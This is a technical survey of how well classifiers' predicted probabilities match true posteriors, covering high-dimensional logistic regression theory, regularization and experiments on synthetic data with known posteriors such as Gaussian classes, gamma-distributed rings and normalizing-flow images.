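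The weight vector is too long because of chance patterns in the training data. When there are many inputs, some happen to correlate with the recorded labels more strongly than they should, and logistic regression gives them extra weight. The training cases then look easier to separate than they are, and scaling up all the weights lowers the training loss further. New cases lack these chance patterns, so the extra weight only adds noise. The effect is similar to applying the original formula to a noisy input without accounting for the noise.

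Even if the fitted weights had the same length as the true weights, the predicted probabilities would be miscalibrated because the fitted weights also differ in direction. For the probabilities to be calibrated, the fitted weights would have to be shorter than the true ones.

Textbook theory misses this bias because it keeps the number of inputs, d, fixed as the number of cases, n, grows. The calibration error is then of order 1/√n and about equally likely to be positive or negative. Bai and colleagues found a consistent sign only by letting d grow with n. In simulations with 100 inputs and between 4 and 100 cases per input, the average calibration curves were almost identical to those predicted by their theory.

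They also tested the result on images, which are not normally distributed. They fitted logistic regression to 25,000 photographs from five classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and then drew new labels from the fitted model so that the true posterior had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. A second logistic regression, trained on the new labels, was overconfident. The first was also overconfident, but less so.

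Whether a linear classifier is overconfident depends on the curve that converts its scores into probabilities. Bai and colleagues proved that, given enough data per input, overconfidence occurs at every confidence level if the curve is symmetric and bends downwards everywhere above one half, as the logistic curve does. They also constructed a wavy curve that produces underconfidence, but only for predictions between about 0.50 and 0.51.

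### Three predictors for the same data

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, added the best possible learner to the comparison. In their data, a randomly chosen vector of true weights turns each input into a signal z with mean 0 and variance 1. Normal noise with standard deviation τ is added to the signal, and the label is positive if the total is above zero. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the true posterior is

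Q = Φ(z/τ)

This is called a probit model. Its curve is similar to the logistic one but approaches 0 and 1 faster.

Computing the true posterior requires the true weights, but the finite-data Bayes predictor can be computed from only the form of the model, the noise level, the distribution the true weights were drawn from, and the training set. It averages the posteriors for all possible weight vectors, giving more influence to vectors that fit the training data well. Logistic regression computes its probabilities from a single fitted weight vector, as if that vector were correct.

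Averaging over all weight vectors usually takes too much computation. In this model, when d is large, an algorithm called approximate message passing gives the same answer for almost every input in a practical number of steps.

Each predictor reduces a new input to one score. Call the scores z for the true posterior, ω for the finite-data Bayes predictor and s for logistic regression. Clarté and colleagues proved that the three scores are jointly normal, with these variances (on the diagonal) and covariances:

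| | z | ω | s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z | 1 | q | m |
| ω | q | q | m |
| s | m | m | r |

The three unknowns q, m and r depend only on n/d, the noise and the strength of regularization. Given the training data, the true signal of a new input is normally distributed around ω with variance 1 − q. This uncertainty adds to the label noise, so the finite-data Bayes predictor is

B = Φ(ω / √(τ² + 1 − q))

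Limited data therefore act like extra noise. For logistic regression, the outcome frequency among inputs with prediction p is

C = Φ((m/r) × log(p/(1−p)) / √(τ² + 1 − m²/r))

The calibration error at p is p − C. Scaling up the weights lowers m/r, whereas m²/r depends only on the weights' direction.

Clarté and colleagues illustrate the result with ten cases per input and noise of 0.5. The true posterior misclassifies 14.8% of new cases, the finite-data Bayes predictor 17.3%, and unregularized logistic regression 17.4%. Almost all of logistic regression's errors beyond 14.8% therefore come from the limited data, and no learning method could have avoided them.

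These error rates also determine the directions of the weights. The scores ω and s have a correlation of about 0.998, so logistic regression ranks inputs almost exactly as the best learner does. Its main fault is the length of its weights. If they had the length at which predictions of 0.9 come true 90% of the time, making them 20% longer in the same direction would lower this frequency to 85.7%, and making them 20% shorter would raise it to 94.5%.

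Among inputs with the same logistic prediction, the true posterior and the finite-data Bayes predictor have the same average, so comparing logistic regression with either gives the same calibration error. But the true posterior varies much more around that average than the Bayes predictor does. A recalibrated logistic regression would therefore be close to the Bayes predictor on individual inputs, but both would still be far from the true posterior.

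Even with unlimited data, logistic regression has a small calibration error here, because the logistic curve doesn't exactly match the probit curve that produced the labels. At noise 2 and a prediction of 0.75, the error levels off near 0.0011.

### Too few cases per input

If there are few enough training cases per input, a linear boundary can separate the two classes perfectly. The weights of logistic regression without regularization then grow without limit, because scaling them up always lowers the loss. Clarté and colleagues observed this below about 2.4 cases per input at noise 2. The threshold is higher when there is less noise, because the labels are easier to separate.

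Nearly all predictions on new cases are then close to 0 or 1. A prediction of 0.75 occurs only for inputs almost exactly on the boundary, where the outcome frequency is 0.5, so the calibration error at 0.75 is 0.25.

The problem is not visible in the training data. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) derived the exact distribution of scores for the classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin. Logistic regression approaches this classifier's direction as its weights grow. Scores on new cases follow a normal distribution within each class, but on the training cases, every score that would have fallen short of the margin equals it exactly.

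In a simulation with 10,000 cases, 4,000 inputs and 15% of cases in the rarer class, this happened to more than half of the rarer class. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in classifiers trained on features of images, film reviews and cells. So a histogram of predictions on training cases can look very different from one on new cases, and only the histogram on new cases is worth comparing with the true posteriors.

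Lyu and colleagues also calculated the calibration error and the mean squared distance from the true posterior separately. Both fall as the number of cases per input rises, and in their simulations both grew as the classes became more unequal. The classifier's probabilities come from a weight vector whose length is fixed at 1, so part of the calibration error reflects that convention rather than what the classifier learned.

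### How many predictions should be extreme?

Clarté and colleagues do not report how often each predictor gives a probability near 0 or 1, but their error rates are enough to calculate this. With noise of 0.5, the true posterior exceeds 0.99 when z/0.5 is above 2.326, that is, when z is above 1.163. About 24% of standard normal values lie more than 1.163 from zero, so about 24% of true posteriors are above 0.99 or below 0.01.

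For the finite-data Bayes predictor, we first need q. Two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. The correlation between ω and the noisy signal that determines the label is √(q/(1 + τ²)), so

error = arccos(√(q/(1 + τ²))) / π

An error of 0.173 corresponds to q = 0.916, while the true posterior has q = 1 and an error of 0.148. The remaining uncertainty about the signal has variance 0.084, which raises the total noise variance from 0.25 to 0.334 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.578. An extreme prediction now requires ω beyond ±1.345. Since ω has a standard deviation of 0.957, this happens for about 16% of inputs.

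The best possible learner's predictions are therefore extreme a third less often than the true posterior is, even though the learner is perfectly calibrated. It is calibrated because each prediction is the average of the true posteriors that remain plausible after training. When it predicts 0.9, the true posterior averages 0.9 and is between 0.82 and 0.98 in about two thirds of cases.

Clarté and colleagues also study data without label noise, where the true posterior is always 0 or 1 and the gap is larger. With five cases per input, the finite-data Bayes predictor misclassifies 8.4% of new cases and gives extreme predictions for only 53% of them.

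| Data | Predictor | Error | Extreme predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n/d = 10, noise 0.5 | True posterior | 14.8% | 24% |
| n/d = 10, noise 0.5 | Finite-data Bayes predictor | 17.3% | 16% |
| n/d = 5, no noise | True posterior | 0% | 100% |
| n/d = 5, no noise | Finite-data Bayes predictor | 8.4% | 53% |

With noise of 0.5, the variance of the finite-data Bayes predictions is 0.131, and that of the true posteriors is 0.148. By the variance identity, the difference of 0.017 is the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true posteriors, so a typical prediction is off by about 0.13. As with the noisy input, stretching the log-odds to match the histogram would make the predictor overconfident. More training data would raise q towards 1 and bring the share of extreme predictions closer to 24%.

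### Which predictor is Bayes-optimal?

Researchers use "Bayes-optimal" for both the true posterior and the finite-data Bayes predictor. Lyu and colleagues apply it to the true posterior, as does most work on calibration. Clarté and colleagues call the true posterior the "oracle" and reserve "Bayes-optimal" for the finite-data predictor. A statement that a network's predictions are less extreme than the Bayes-optimal ones can therefore be a comparison with either the true posterior or the finite-data predictor.

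A model's distance from the true posterior shows how much of the data-generating process it has failed to capture, for whatever reason, while its distance from the finite-data Bayes predictor shows how much more it could have learned from the same training set. In the example with noise of 0.5, a model whose predictions are extreme 16% of the time is far from the true posterior but may match the finite-data Bayes predictor exactly.

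It seems clearer to keep "Bayes-optimal posterior" for the true posterior, because it depends only on the process and the input. The finite-data Bayes predictor also depends on the training set and the prior (the assumed distribution of possible processes). It is no longer guaranteed to be calibrated if the prior is wrong. But it is the fairer benchmark for a training method, since no method can be expected to recover information missing from the training set.

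### Regularization changes both length and direction

Logistic regression usually includes a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weights. Clarté and colleagues found that strengthening this penalty turns overconfidence into underconfidence, as one would expect when the weights become shorter. (Deep networks bring further complications, which the experiments on smoothing take up.)

Practitioners choose the penalty strength by testing values on held-out cases. Clarté and colleagues compared the value that minimizes classification error with the one that minimizes log loss. Both values gave almost the same accuracy. In most settings the log-loss value gave less overconfident predictions, and with few cases per input it made them slightly underconfident. With more data and more noise, it sometimes gave more overconfident predictions than the other value.

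However, better calibration came with worse estimates for individual inputs. Among inputs with a logistic prediction of 0.75, the finite-data Bayes predictions varied more under the log-loss value than under the classification-error value. This is because classification error depends only on the direction of the weights, so minimizing it gives the best available direction. Log loss also depends on their length, so the weights that minimize it can have a better length but a slightly worse direction.

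This trade-off is avoidable because temperature scaling can correct the length of the weights afterwards. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Rethinking Early Stopping* for two normal classes with the same covariance. They define a model's "expertise" as a number that depends only on the direction of its weights, and its "confidence" as the length of the weights, adjusted for the spread of the inputs. The model is calibrated exactly when the two are equal. In the example with classes centred at 0 and 3, the expertise is 3. The true posterior has a confidence of 3, but the halved log-odds have a confidence of 1.5, so the halved predictor is underconfident.

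Berta and colleagues then calculated both parts of the log loss, calibration and refinement, for regularized logistic regression. In an example with 2,000 cases, 1,000 inputs and a lowest possible error of 10%, one penalty gave the best calibration, another gave the lowest refinement loss, and the penalty with the lowest total loss lay between them. Choosing the penalty with the lowest refinement loss and then rescaling lowered the log loss by 2%, and by up to 25% in other settings.

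As the penalty is relaxed, either calibration error or refinement error can reach its minimum first, depending on the data. Calibration error usually does if most inputs are about equally informative, and refinement error if there are a few informative inputs among many poor ones. A single penalty therefore cannot be relied on to minimize both.

Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, show how to correct the predicted probabilities using the angle between the fitted and true weights. Their method rescales the score, adds random noise that increases with the angle, and averages the resulting probabilities over that noise. If the fitted weights are at right angles to the true ones, every prediction becomes the overall frequency of the positive class. They prove that the corrected probabilities approach C, the best possible function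 of the score, as n and d grow.

Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept to the score on held-out cases. As the held-out set grows, it converges to the same answer for probit data. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) analyses another simple correction, an alternative to temperature scaling, in high-dimensional logistic regression.

Li and Sur also tested their correction on features from trained networks, using labels simulated from known weights. On CIFAR-10 image features, the correction lowered the ECE from 0.124 to 0.020. Platt scaling reached 0.056 with 100 held-out cases and 0.026 with 500. But this comparison favours their method, because the correction used the true angle. Their procedure for estimating the angle from the training data worked on simulated normal inputs but was unstable on real features.

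### More parameters and more layers

In the models so far, each input has one weight, so adding parameters also means adding inputs. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, separated the two with a random features model. This is a network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the last layer, and the weights into the hidden layer keep their random starting values. The hidden layer can grow while the number of inputs stays the same.

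The experiments used two training cases per input. With almost no regularization, overconfidence was worst when the network had just enough parameters to separate the training data. It fell as the network grew beyond that point, so extra parameters can improve calibration. Choosing the regularization strength to maximize accuracy removed the corresponding peak in classification error but not the peak in overconfidence. Choosing it to minimize log loss gave better calibration, though the network went from overconfident to underconfident as it grew.

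Temperature scaling removed the peak and, at a prediction of 0.75, reduced the calibration error to around 0.1%. Tuning for accuracy and then rescaling gave the lowest classification error and good calibration, and its estimates for individual inputs were better than those of the network tuned for log loss. This supports Berta and colleagues' recommendation to work in that order.

Empirical Bayes was the best calibrated of the practical methods. It chooses the penalty from the training data alone and then averages over plausible weights. The Laplace approximation to this averaging takes less computation and assumes the plausible weights are normally distributed around the fitted ones. It always reduced confidence, which improved calibration when the fitted model was overconfident but worsened it when the model was already well calibrated.

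Random features leave out a central part of deep learning, because the hidden layer does not adapt to the task. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) calculates the best achievable error for networks that learn all their layers. A network with random weights produces the labels, and the learner is given its architecture but not its weights. The hidden layers are about as wide as the input, and there are about as many training cases as weights, so both numbers grow with the square of d.

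The amount the best learner can extract changes abruptly as the data grows. With enough data, it begins to recover individual hidden units of the target network, starting in the layers nearest the input. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) finds a series of such transitions. With two hidden layers, the best learner can learn nothing until the number of cases is of the order of d times the width of the first hidden layer.

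These two papers calculate prediction error and the recovery of hidden features, not the calibration of class probabilities. Still, the argument that the finite-data Bayes predictor is calibrated holds for any family of networks, provided the prior is correct. In a classification task with too little data to recover the hidden units, the best learner would have to predict moderate probabilities even if the true posteriors were close to 0 or 1.

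Barbier and colleagues found that, for some target networks, practical algorithms can settle on inferior solutions even when the data contain enough information for a better one. A trained deep network can therefore differ from the true posterior both because its data are limited and because its training algorithm did not find the best solution. No formula yet separates the two effects on calibration for deep networks.

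## Experiments on simple data whose posterior has a formula

The cross-entropy argument implies that a network's predictions would match the true posterior with unlimited data and perfect training. No formula gives the gap for a deep network trained in practice, but an experimenter can measure it using data from a known process. The experimenter chooses how common each class is and how its inputs are distributed, then draws a class and an input from that class for each example. The network trains only on these inputs and labels. Bayes' rule gives the true posterior at any input, even one far from all the training data, so the experimenter can compare it with the network's prediction there.

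If test points come from the same process as the training data, averages mostly reflect common inputs. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) instead spaces its inputs evenly between −3 and 3, because its two normal distributions would otherwise put most cases near their centres, where the posterior is close to 0 or 1. The formula for the posterior remains valid at every input, but an average over evenly spaced points counts rare inputs as heavily as common ones. The mean KL divergence therefore no longer equals the log loss that the model could avoid in use.

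### What the measures detect

The most informative comparison is a plot of predicted log-odds against true log-odds, with one point per test case. If the model matches the posterior, all the points lie on the diagonal. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) includes a similar plot of probabilities for two overlapping normal classes. A support vector machine's predictions curve away from the diagonal, underestimating high probabilities and overestimating low ones. The paper calls this plot a reliability diagram, although its horizontal axis shows the true posterior and it doesn't use outcome frequencies.

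A slope below one in such a plot doesn't establish underconfidence. In the example with centres at 0 and 3, the underconfident predictor with halved log-odds gives points on a line with slope one half. The calibrated predictor that receives only a noisy input also gives points centred on a line with slope one half, but they scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1.5. To check calibration, one has to group cases by prediction, not by true posterior, and average the true posteriors in each group.

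Plots can also show roughness that averages miss. In *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025), a network's class probabilities were close to those from a standard Bayesian computation but looked "jittery", changing too erratically when the input changed slightly. The paper suggests that the 12-layer network may have been too complex for the task.

Single numbers are easier to compare across models. Besides the mean KL divergence and the ECE, some researchers use the Wasserstein distance between the histograms of predictions and true posteriors. To compute it, one sorts the predictions and the posteriors separately, pairs them by rank, and averages the absolute differences.

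A small example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose the true posterior is 0.9 for half the inputs and 0.1 for the other half:

| Predictions for the two groups | ECE | Mean KL divergence | Wasserstein distance | Extreme predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.1 (true posterior) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.4 | 0% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.116 | 0.2 | 0% |
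| 0.995 and 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.209 | 0.095 | 100% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 (reversed) | 0.8 | 1.758 | 0 | 0% |

The ECE does not measure the information a classifier loses. This matters in physics, where researchers turn classifier outputs into likelihood ratios. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers can recalibrate such a classifier even when its likelihood ratio is a poor approximation of the true one.

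The Wasserstein distance compares only the histograms, so it is zero for a model that gets every input backwards. The share of extreme predictions has the same weakness, and it also ignores any change that does not cross the threshold.

Only the KL divergence is zero exactly when the model matches the posterior, but it doesn't distinguish miscalibration from lost information. Near 0 and 1, it also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Predicting 0.99 when the truth is 0.999 gives a divergence of 0.007, while predicting 0.999 when the truth is 0.99 gives 0.014. This is why the overconfident model in the table has a larger KL divergence than the underconfident one, despite a smaller ECE.

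### One input and two normal classes

In *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network*, Xie trained networks on three problems, each with one input and two equally common, normally distributed classes. In the first problem, the classes had means of 0 and 3 and equal variances. After 100 batches of training data, the network's output curve was nearly identical to the posterior.

In the other two problems, class 1 has a standard deviation of 2 and class 2 has a standard deviation of 1. The log-odds then form a parabola, and the wider class is more likely on both sides of the narrower one. When class 2 is centred at 1, its posterior is above one half between about x = −0.2 and x = 2.8, with a peak of 0.70. The network's predicted probabilities still differed noticeably from the true posterior after 100 batches but were reasonably accurate after 1,000.

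The third problem only moves the centre of class 2 to 3. Its log-odds are now

3x − 0.375x² − 3.81

which cross zero near x = 1.6 and again near x = 6.4. After 1,000 batches, the network had learned the first crossing but not the second, and even after 10,000 its output was far from the posterior.

Xie suggests that the network had too little data on the right, and the normal distributions support this. About one case in 18 lies beyond the second crossing in the second problem, compared with about one in 2,000 in the third. Even if the error added a full unit of log loss to every case beyond 6.4, the average loss would rise by only about 0.0005. The evidence is one plot for each problem, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

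Estimates can be accurate even where data are scarce. In *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers*, Rizvi, Pettee and Nachman (2023) used two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0.2 apart. They trained 100 networks, each on a million cases (a quarter of them held out for validation), and averaged their implied likelihood ratios. With cross-entropy loss, this average stayed within 3% of the true ratio even beyond x = ±4, where only about 7 cases in 100,000 lie.

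The likely reason is how these networks extrapolate. They use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. This makes the network piecewise linear, and far enough in any direction it stays on a single piece, so its log-odds continue in a straight line. The true log-odds here are also a straight line, 0.2x, so the network can learn the slope where data are plentiful and still be accurate where they are scarce. Xie's third posterior reverses direction after its peak, so a straight line fitted to the left of the peak cannot match it on the right.

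Rizvi and colleagues also tested data with two input variables. When the classes differed only in their centres, four loss functions did equally well once each had a suitable output function. When the classes differed in spread or correlation, the less common maximum likelihood classifier loss came significantly closer to the true likelihood ratio than cross-entropy did. This ranking depends partly on how error is measured. Estimating a likelihood ratio of 100 as 200 is a large error in the ratio, but if the classes are equally common, it changes the probability only from 0.990 to 0.995.

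### Nine thousand versions of the same problem

Finding which features of the data matter most takes more than a few examples, so Pan, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Deep Neural Networks as Probability Estimators*, trained a network on 10,000 cases from each of 9,000 versions of the problem with two normally distributed classes. They varied the share of class 1 from 0.1 to 0.9, the class centres from 0 to ±9, and each class's standard deviation from 1 to 10. They then compared each network's predictions with the posterior at evenly spaced inputs from −35 to 35, using KL divergence and absolute difference, which gave almost 1.3 million comparisons.

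The class shares made little difference. The errors depended much more on the density of the data at the test point and on what Pan and colleagues call sparsity, which is the difference between the two classes' contributions to the density, divided by their sum. Sparsity equals |2Q − 1|, so it measures how far the true posterior is from one half. A posterior of 0.99, for example, gives a sparsity of 0.98. Most of the large errors occurred where inputs were rare and one class was almost certain. Pan and colleagues note that these conditions are common when the classes are narrow or far apart.

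One of their examples has the same structure as Xie's third problem. Class 1 makes up 60% of cases and has centre −7 and standard deviation 1, while class 2 has centre 7 and standard deviation 8. To the left of class 1's centre, the true posterior begins to favour class 2 at about x = −10.1, and class 2's probability is above 0.999 by x = −12. The network's predictions departed sharply from the posterior to the left of −10. Training data would have been sparse there, with about 70 cases, more than 90% of them from class 2.

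In another example, both classes had a standard deviation of 5 and the centres were at −2 and 2. The error stayed small everywhere, even beyond ±20. Pan and colleagues conclude that low density and a near-certain class are necessary but not sufficient for large errors. They don't explain the exception, but equal standard deviations make the true log-odds a straight line, here 0.16x, which is easy to extrapolate. This may also be why, across all the experiments, classes with equal standard deviations gave smaller errors than the general trend would suggest.

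The test points were evenly spaced, so the average errors are a poor guide to performance on typical cases. In the example with the error on the left, more than a third of the test points are in that region, but fewer than 1% of cases come from it.

Pan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern with ten classes. They placed handwritten digits on a plane, fitted a normal distribution to each digit, and trained a second network to turn any point on the plane into an image. If different points always produce different images, the posterior for the point is also the posterior for the image. A classifier trained on 60,000 such images was generally accurate. Its errors were again concentrated where the density was low, such as between the areas of two digits.

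### Six methods on two rings

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared different kinds of model and directly examined the edges of the data. Each case is a point on a plane. Its direction from the origin is random and carries no information about its class, while its distance from the origin, the radius, follows a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail. The two classes are equally common and form overlapping rings. The average radius is 10 for the inner class and 18 for the outer class in dataset A, and 6 and 12 in dataset B.

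The posterior depends only on the radius, but the models receive the two coordinates and have to discover the circular pattern. Even the true posterior classifies only about 74% of cases correctly. Grefsrud and colleagues trained every model on seven amounts of data, from 250 to 10,000 cases, and tested it on another 10,000. The neural networks had three hidden layers of 200 ReLU units. They also tested two sets of points well outside the data, at radii of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000:

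| Method | How it makes a prediction | Probability of the outer class well outside the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network ensemble | averages 20 separately trained networks | close to 1 |
| Ensemble with conflictual loss | also biases half the networks towards each class | close to 1 |
| Evidential deep learning | one network outputs a distribution over probabilities | close to 1 on B, erratic around 0.9 on A |
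| Monte Carlo dropout | averages 200 runs of one network with random parts switched off | close to 1 |
| Gaussian process | assumes that nearby inputs have similar log-odds | about 0.5 |
| Dirichlet process mixture | models the density of inputs and classes together | about 0.5 with little data, drifting towards 1 with more |

Grefsrud and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean agreement with the true posterior at each input, and their main finding is about this agreement. All six methods did reasonably well out to a radius of about 30 in dataset A and 20 in dataset B, and more training data brought them closer to the posterior, even though a network of this size has roughly 81,000 adjustable parameters, eight times the largest number of training cases. They stopped training when the loss on held-out data no longer improved and kept the best of 20 runs, which they acknowledge favours good calibration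 overall.

The methods' predictions diverged at larger radii. In dataset B, the networks matched the posterior almost perfectly. In dataset A, they first underestimated the probability of the outer class and then overestimated it. The Gaussian process and the Dirichlet process mixture gave probabilities too close to one half in the tails of both datasets.

The posteriors themselves explain much of this. The paper lists each gamma distribution's parameters as shape and then scale, but only the reverse order reproduces the best possible accuracy that it reports. With that order, the true posterior for the outer class is:

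| Radius | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset A | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Dataset B | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.985 | 0.995 |

In dataset B, the posterior keeps rising towards 1, and so do the networks' predictions. In dataset A, the posterior peaks at 0.81, where data are already becoming scarce, and then falls. Most of the networks extrapolated as they did in dataset B, so at a radius of 100 they gave a probability close to 1 to the class that was almost certainly wrong.

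Even the agreement on dataset B looks better on the probability scale than it would on the log-odds scale. The true log-odds grow only from 5.2 at a radius of 100 to 9.8 at 1,000, whereas a ReLU network's log-odds normally grow in proportion to the radius at large radii. Both give probabilities very close to 1, so a plot of probabilities would not show the difference.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that this behaviour is common to ReLU networks, which almost always make very confident predictions far enough from the data. Grefsrud and colleagues tried to avoid it by changing the size of the networks and other training settings, but the networks that gave moderate predictions far away also tended to do badly on ordinary test cases. Replacing ReLU with tanh, which levels off, lowered the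 distant predictions to around 0.8, but they still varied widely with direction on dataset A and didn't settle at one half.

### Errors in the tails can go either way

The true posterior for a rare input depends on the ratio of the class densities, which can be moderate even when both densities are tiny. So neither the input's rarity nor its position far out on one class's side determines whether the prediction should be moderate or extreme. At a radius of 30 in dataset A, a prediction near 1 is overconfident and a prediction of 0.5 is underconfident. At a radius of 60, the posterior is 0.55, so a Gaussian process, whose predictions return to 0.5 far from the training data, would be nearly right.

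The right prediction at large radii depends on how much prior knowledge of the data we assume. Fewer than one case in 10,000 in dataset A lies beyond a radius of 60, so a model could hardly learn from the labels alone that the posterior falls back there. Someone who knew that the radii followed gamma distributions could estimate their parameters from cases at smaller radii and predict the reversal.

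Grefsrud and colleagues use a simple calculation to make a related point about the trade-off between bias and caution. If a region contains n training cases, s of them positive, the observed frequency s/n is an unbiased estimate, but it gives a probability of 1 when the only case is positive. Adding one imaginary case of each class changes the estimate to (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2/3 after one positive case and 1/2 with no data. This estimate is more cautious but biased towards one half. No method can be unbiased for every frequency and also return to one half where it has no data.

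These errors barely affect averages over the whole test set. Only about 4% of cases in dataset A have a radius above 30, so an error of 0.15 on every one of them would add just 0.006 to a model's mean absolute error. Grefsrud and colleagues calculated the ECE, the Wasserstein distance, the mean KL divergence, the log loss and a simpler calibration score, both on all test cases and on the tails alone. On dataset B, the Gaussian process and the Dirichlet process mixture scored visibly worse in the tails, but the overall averages did not necessarily reflect this. The measures were also noisy and sometimes ranked the models differently.

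Grouping by prediction also hides tail errors by mixing them with accurate predictions. Suppose a model predicts 0.6 at a radius of 40 in dataset A, where the posterior is 0.78. In a reliability diagram, that case shares a bin with the many cases near a radius of 13, whose posterior is about 0.6. The error shows only if the bin consists mostly of tail cases. This happened on dataset A, where the networks' highest predictions came largely from the tail and the reliability diagrams showed overconfidence in the bins near 1. The networks did not have this problem on dataset B.

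When the posterior is known, it makes sense to report errors separately for common and rare inputs, or to plot them against the density of the data. The share of predictions above 0.99 or below 0.01 is not reported for any of these experiments, although Grefsrud and colleagues show histograms. Interpreting that share would also require knowing how often the true posterior falls in the same ranges. In dataset A, for example, the true posterior for the outer class never exceeds 0.81, so any predicted probability above 0.99 for that class is overconfident.

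### From two inputs to large networks

Ordinary training can bring a network close to a simple posterior, but with only one or two inputs, the training data cover the input space unusually densely. If we divide each of two inputs into ten intervals, 10,000 training cases give an average of 100 per cell. With ten inputs, there are ten billion cells, and almost all of them are empty. We therefore can't infer much about images or text from the close agreement in the bulk of the rings, because a new image or text may be of a common kind and still be unlike anything in the training set.

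The direction of the errors may change too. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on image and text datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs or drawings of objects the networks had seen only in photographs. The predictions usually moved towards the overall class frequencies, not towards 0 or 1. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms determine the output. They found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

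This doesn't contradict Hein's result. Multiplying a point's coordinates by 100 moves it far along a straight line, where a ReLU network has to become linear. An unfamiliar image differs from a familiar one in its pattern, but its pixel values are in the same range. Kang and colleagues had no true posteriors, so they couldn't check whether the more moderate predictions were correct. Their experiments do show that we can't reliably infer what a large network will do with an unusual photograph from the extreme predictions outside the rings.

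Rankings of methods may not carry over either. In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) studied methods that produce a set of predictions for each input, such as those from the members of an ensemble. Hoarau calls a method epistemically calibrated if, among inputs with the same set of predictions, the outcome frequency equals the average of the set. The variance within the set then equals the mean squared distance of its predictions from that frequency, so disagreement among the predictions accurately measures their error. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because inputs with the same average prediction but different amounts of disagreement are grouped separately. However, it still compares predictions with frequencies, not with the posterior for each input.

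On simulated data from two overlapping normal classes, every Bayesian and ensemble method except random forests did well, and Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfect. Hoarau then tested the methods on CIFAR-10, where they had to predict from a compressed version of each image whether it belonged to one particular class. There, Bayesian logistic regression did worse than every other Bayesian and ensemble method except random forests. It had done well on the simulated data because two normal classes with a linear boundary fit its assumptions exactly. The network in Rizvi and colleagues' experiment extrapolated accurately for a similar reason, since both the true log-odds and the network's were straight lines.

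## Experiments on images with a computed or assigned posterior

Photographs don't come with a formula for their true posterior, so experimenters have to supply one, and they have done so in two ways. One is to replace the photographs with generated images. An experimenter fits a generative model with a computable probability density to each class, and Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for every image that the model generates. The other is to keep the photographs and replace their labels: the experimenter assigns each photograph a probability and draws its label at random with that probability. (Asking many people to label the same photograph gives only a substitute for the true posterior, and belongs with the other substitutes.)

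### How a normalizing flow gives a posterior

A normalizing flow is a generative model that turns random noise into an image through an invertible function. Every image x therefore comes from exactly one noise vector z, and its density depends on how common that noise is and how much the function stretches space around it:

log p(x) = log q(z) − log(stretch at z)

If a function doubles a single number, for instance, the values spread over twice the range and their density halves. For an image, the stretch is the absolute determinant of the matrix of derivatives of every pixel value with respect to every noise value. Designers of flows restrict the function so that this determinant is quick to compute. This restriction makes the images somewhat less sharp than those from other image generators.

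Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, introduced the use of flows as a yardstick for image classifiers. They used the same function for all classes but gave each class its own normal distribution of noise, with a different centre and the same covariance. The stretch at an image is then the same for every class, so it cancels when two classes are compared:

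p_j(x) / p_k(x) = q_j(z) / q_k(z)

The true posterior for a generated picture is therefore the posterior for its noise vector, and the noise vectors come from normal classes like those in the simple experiments. Theisen and colleagues proved that an invertible transformation of the input also leaves the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach, unchanged. For two equally common classes whose centres are d standard deviations apart, the Bayes error is Φ(−d/2). With d = 3, this is 6.7%, as in the example with centres at 0 and 3. With more classes, they needed numerical integration, which limited them to colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

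A single flow can also produce easy and hard versions of the same task. Theisen and colleagues multiplied the noise covariance by τ², which divides d by τ. They call τ a "temperature", but it is unrelated to temperature scaling. If d is 3 at τ = 1, the Bayes error rises to 22.7% at τ = 2 and falls to 0.13% at τ = 0.5.

The experiments used versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing) generated at various temperatures, with convolutional networks trained on 60,000 images of each. The networks came close to the Bayes error at low temperatures, but a clear gap appeared above a temperature of about 1.5 for digits and 1 for clothing. At a temperature of 1, the Bayes error for clothing was 3.4%. Newer types of network did better than older ones, but even the best had an error well above 3.4%.

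Part of that gap may be unavoidable, since 60,000 images may be too few for any learner to reach the Bayes error, as Theisen and colleagues point out. They also compared error rates, not probabilities, and a network that reaches the Bayes error could still be badly underconfident. The halved log-odds in the normal example, for instance, are underconfident but have the best possible accuracy.

### Best possible predictions for animal faces

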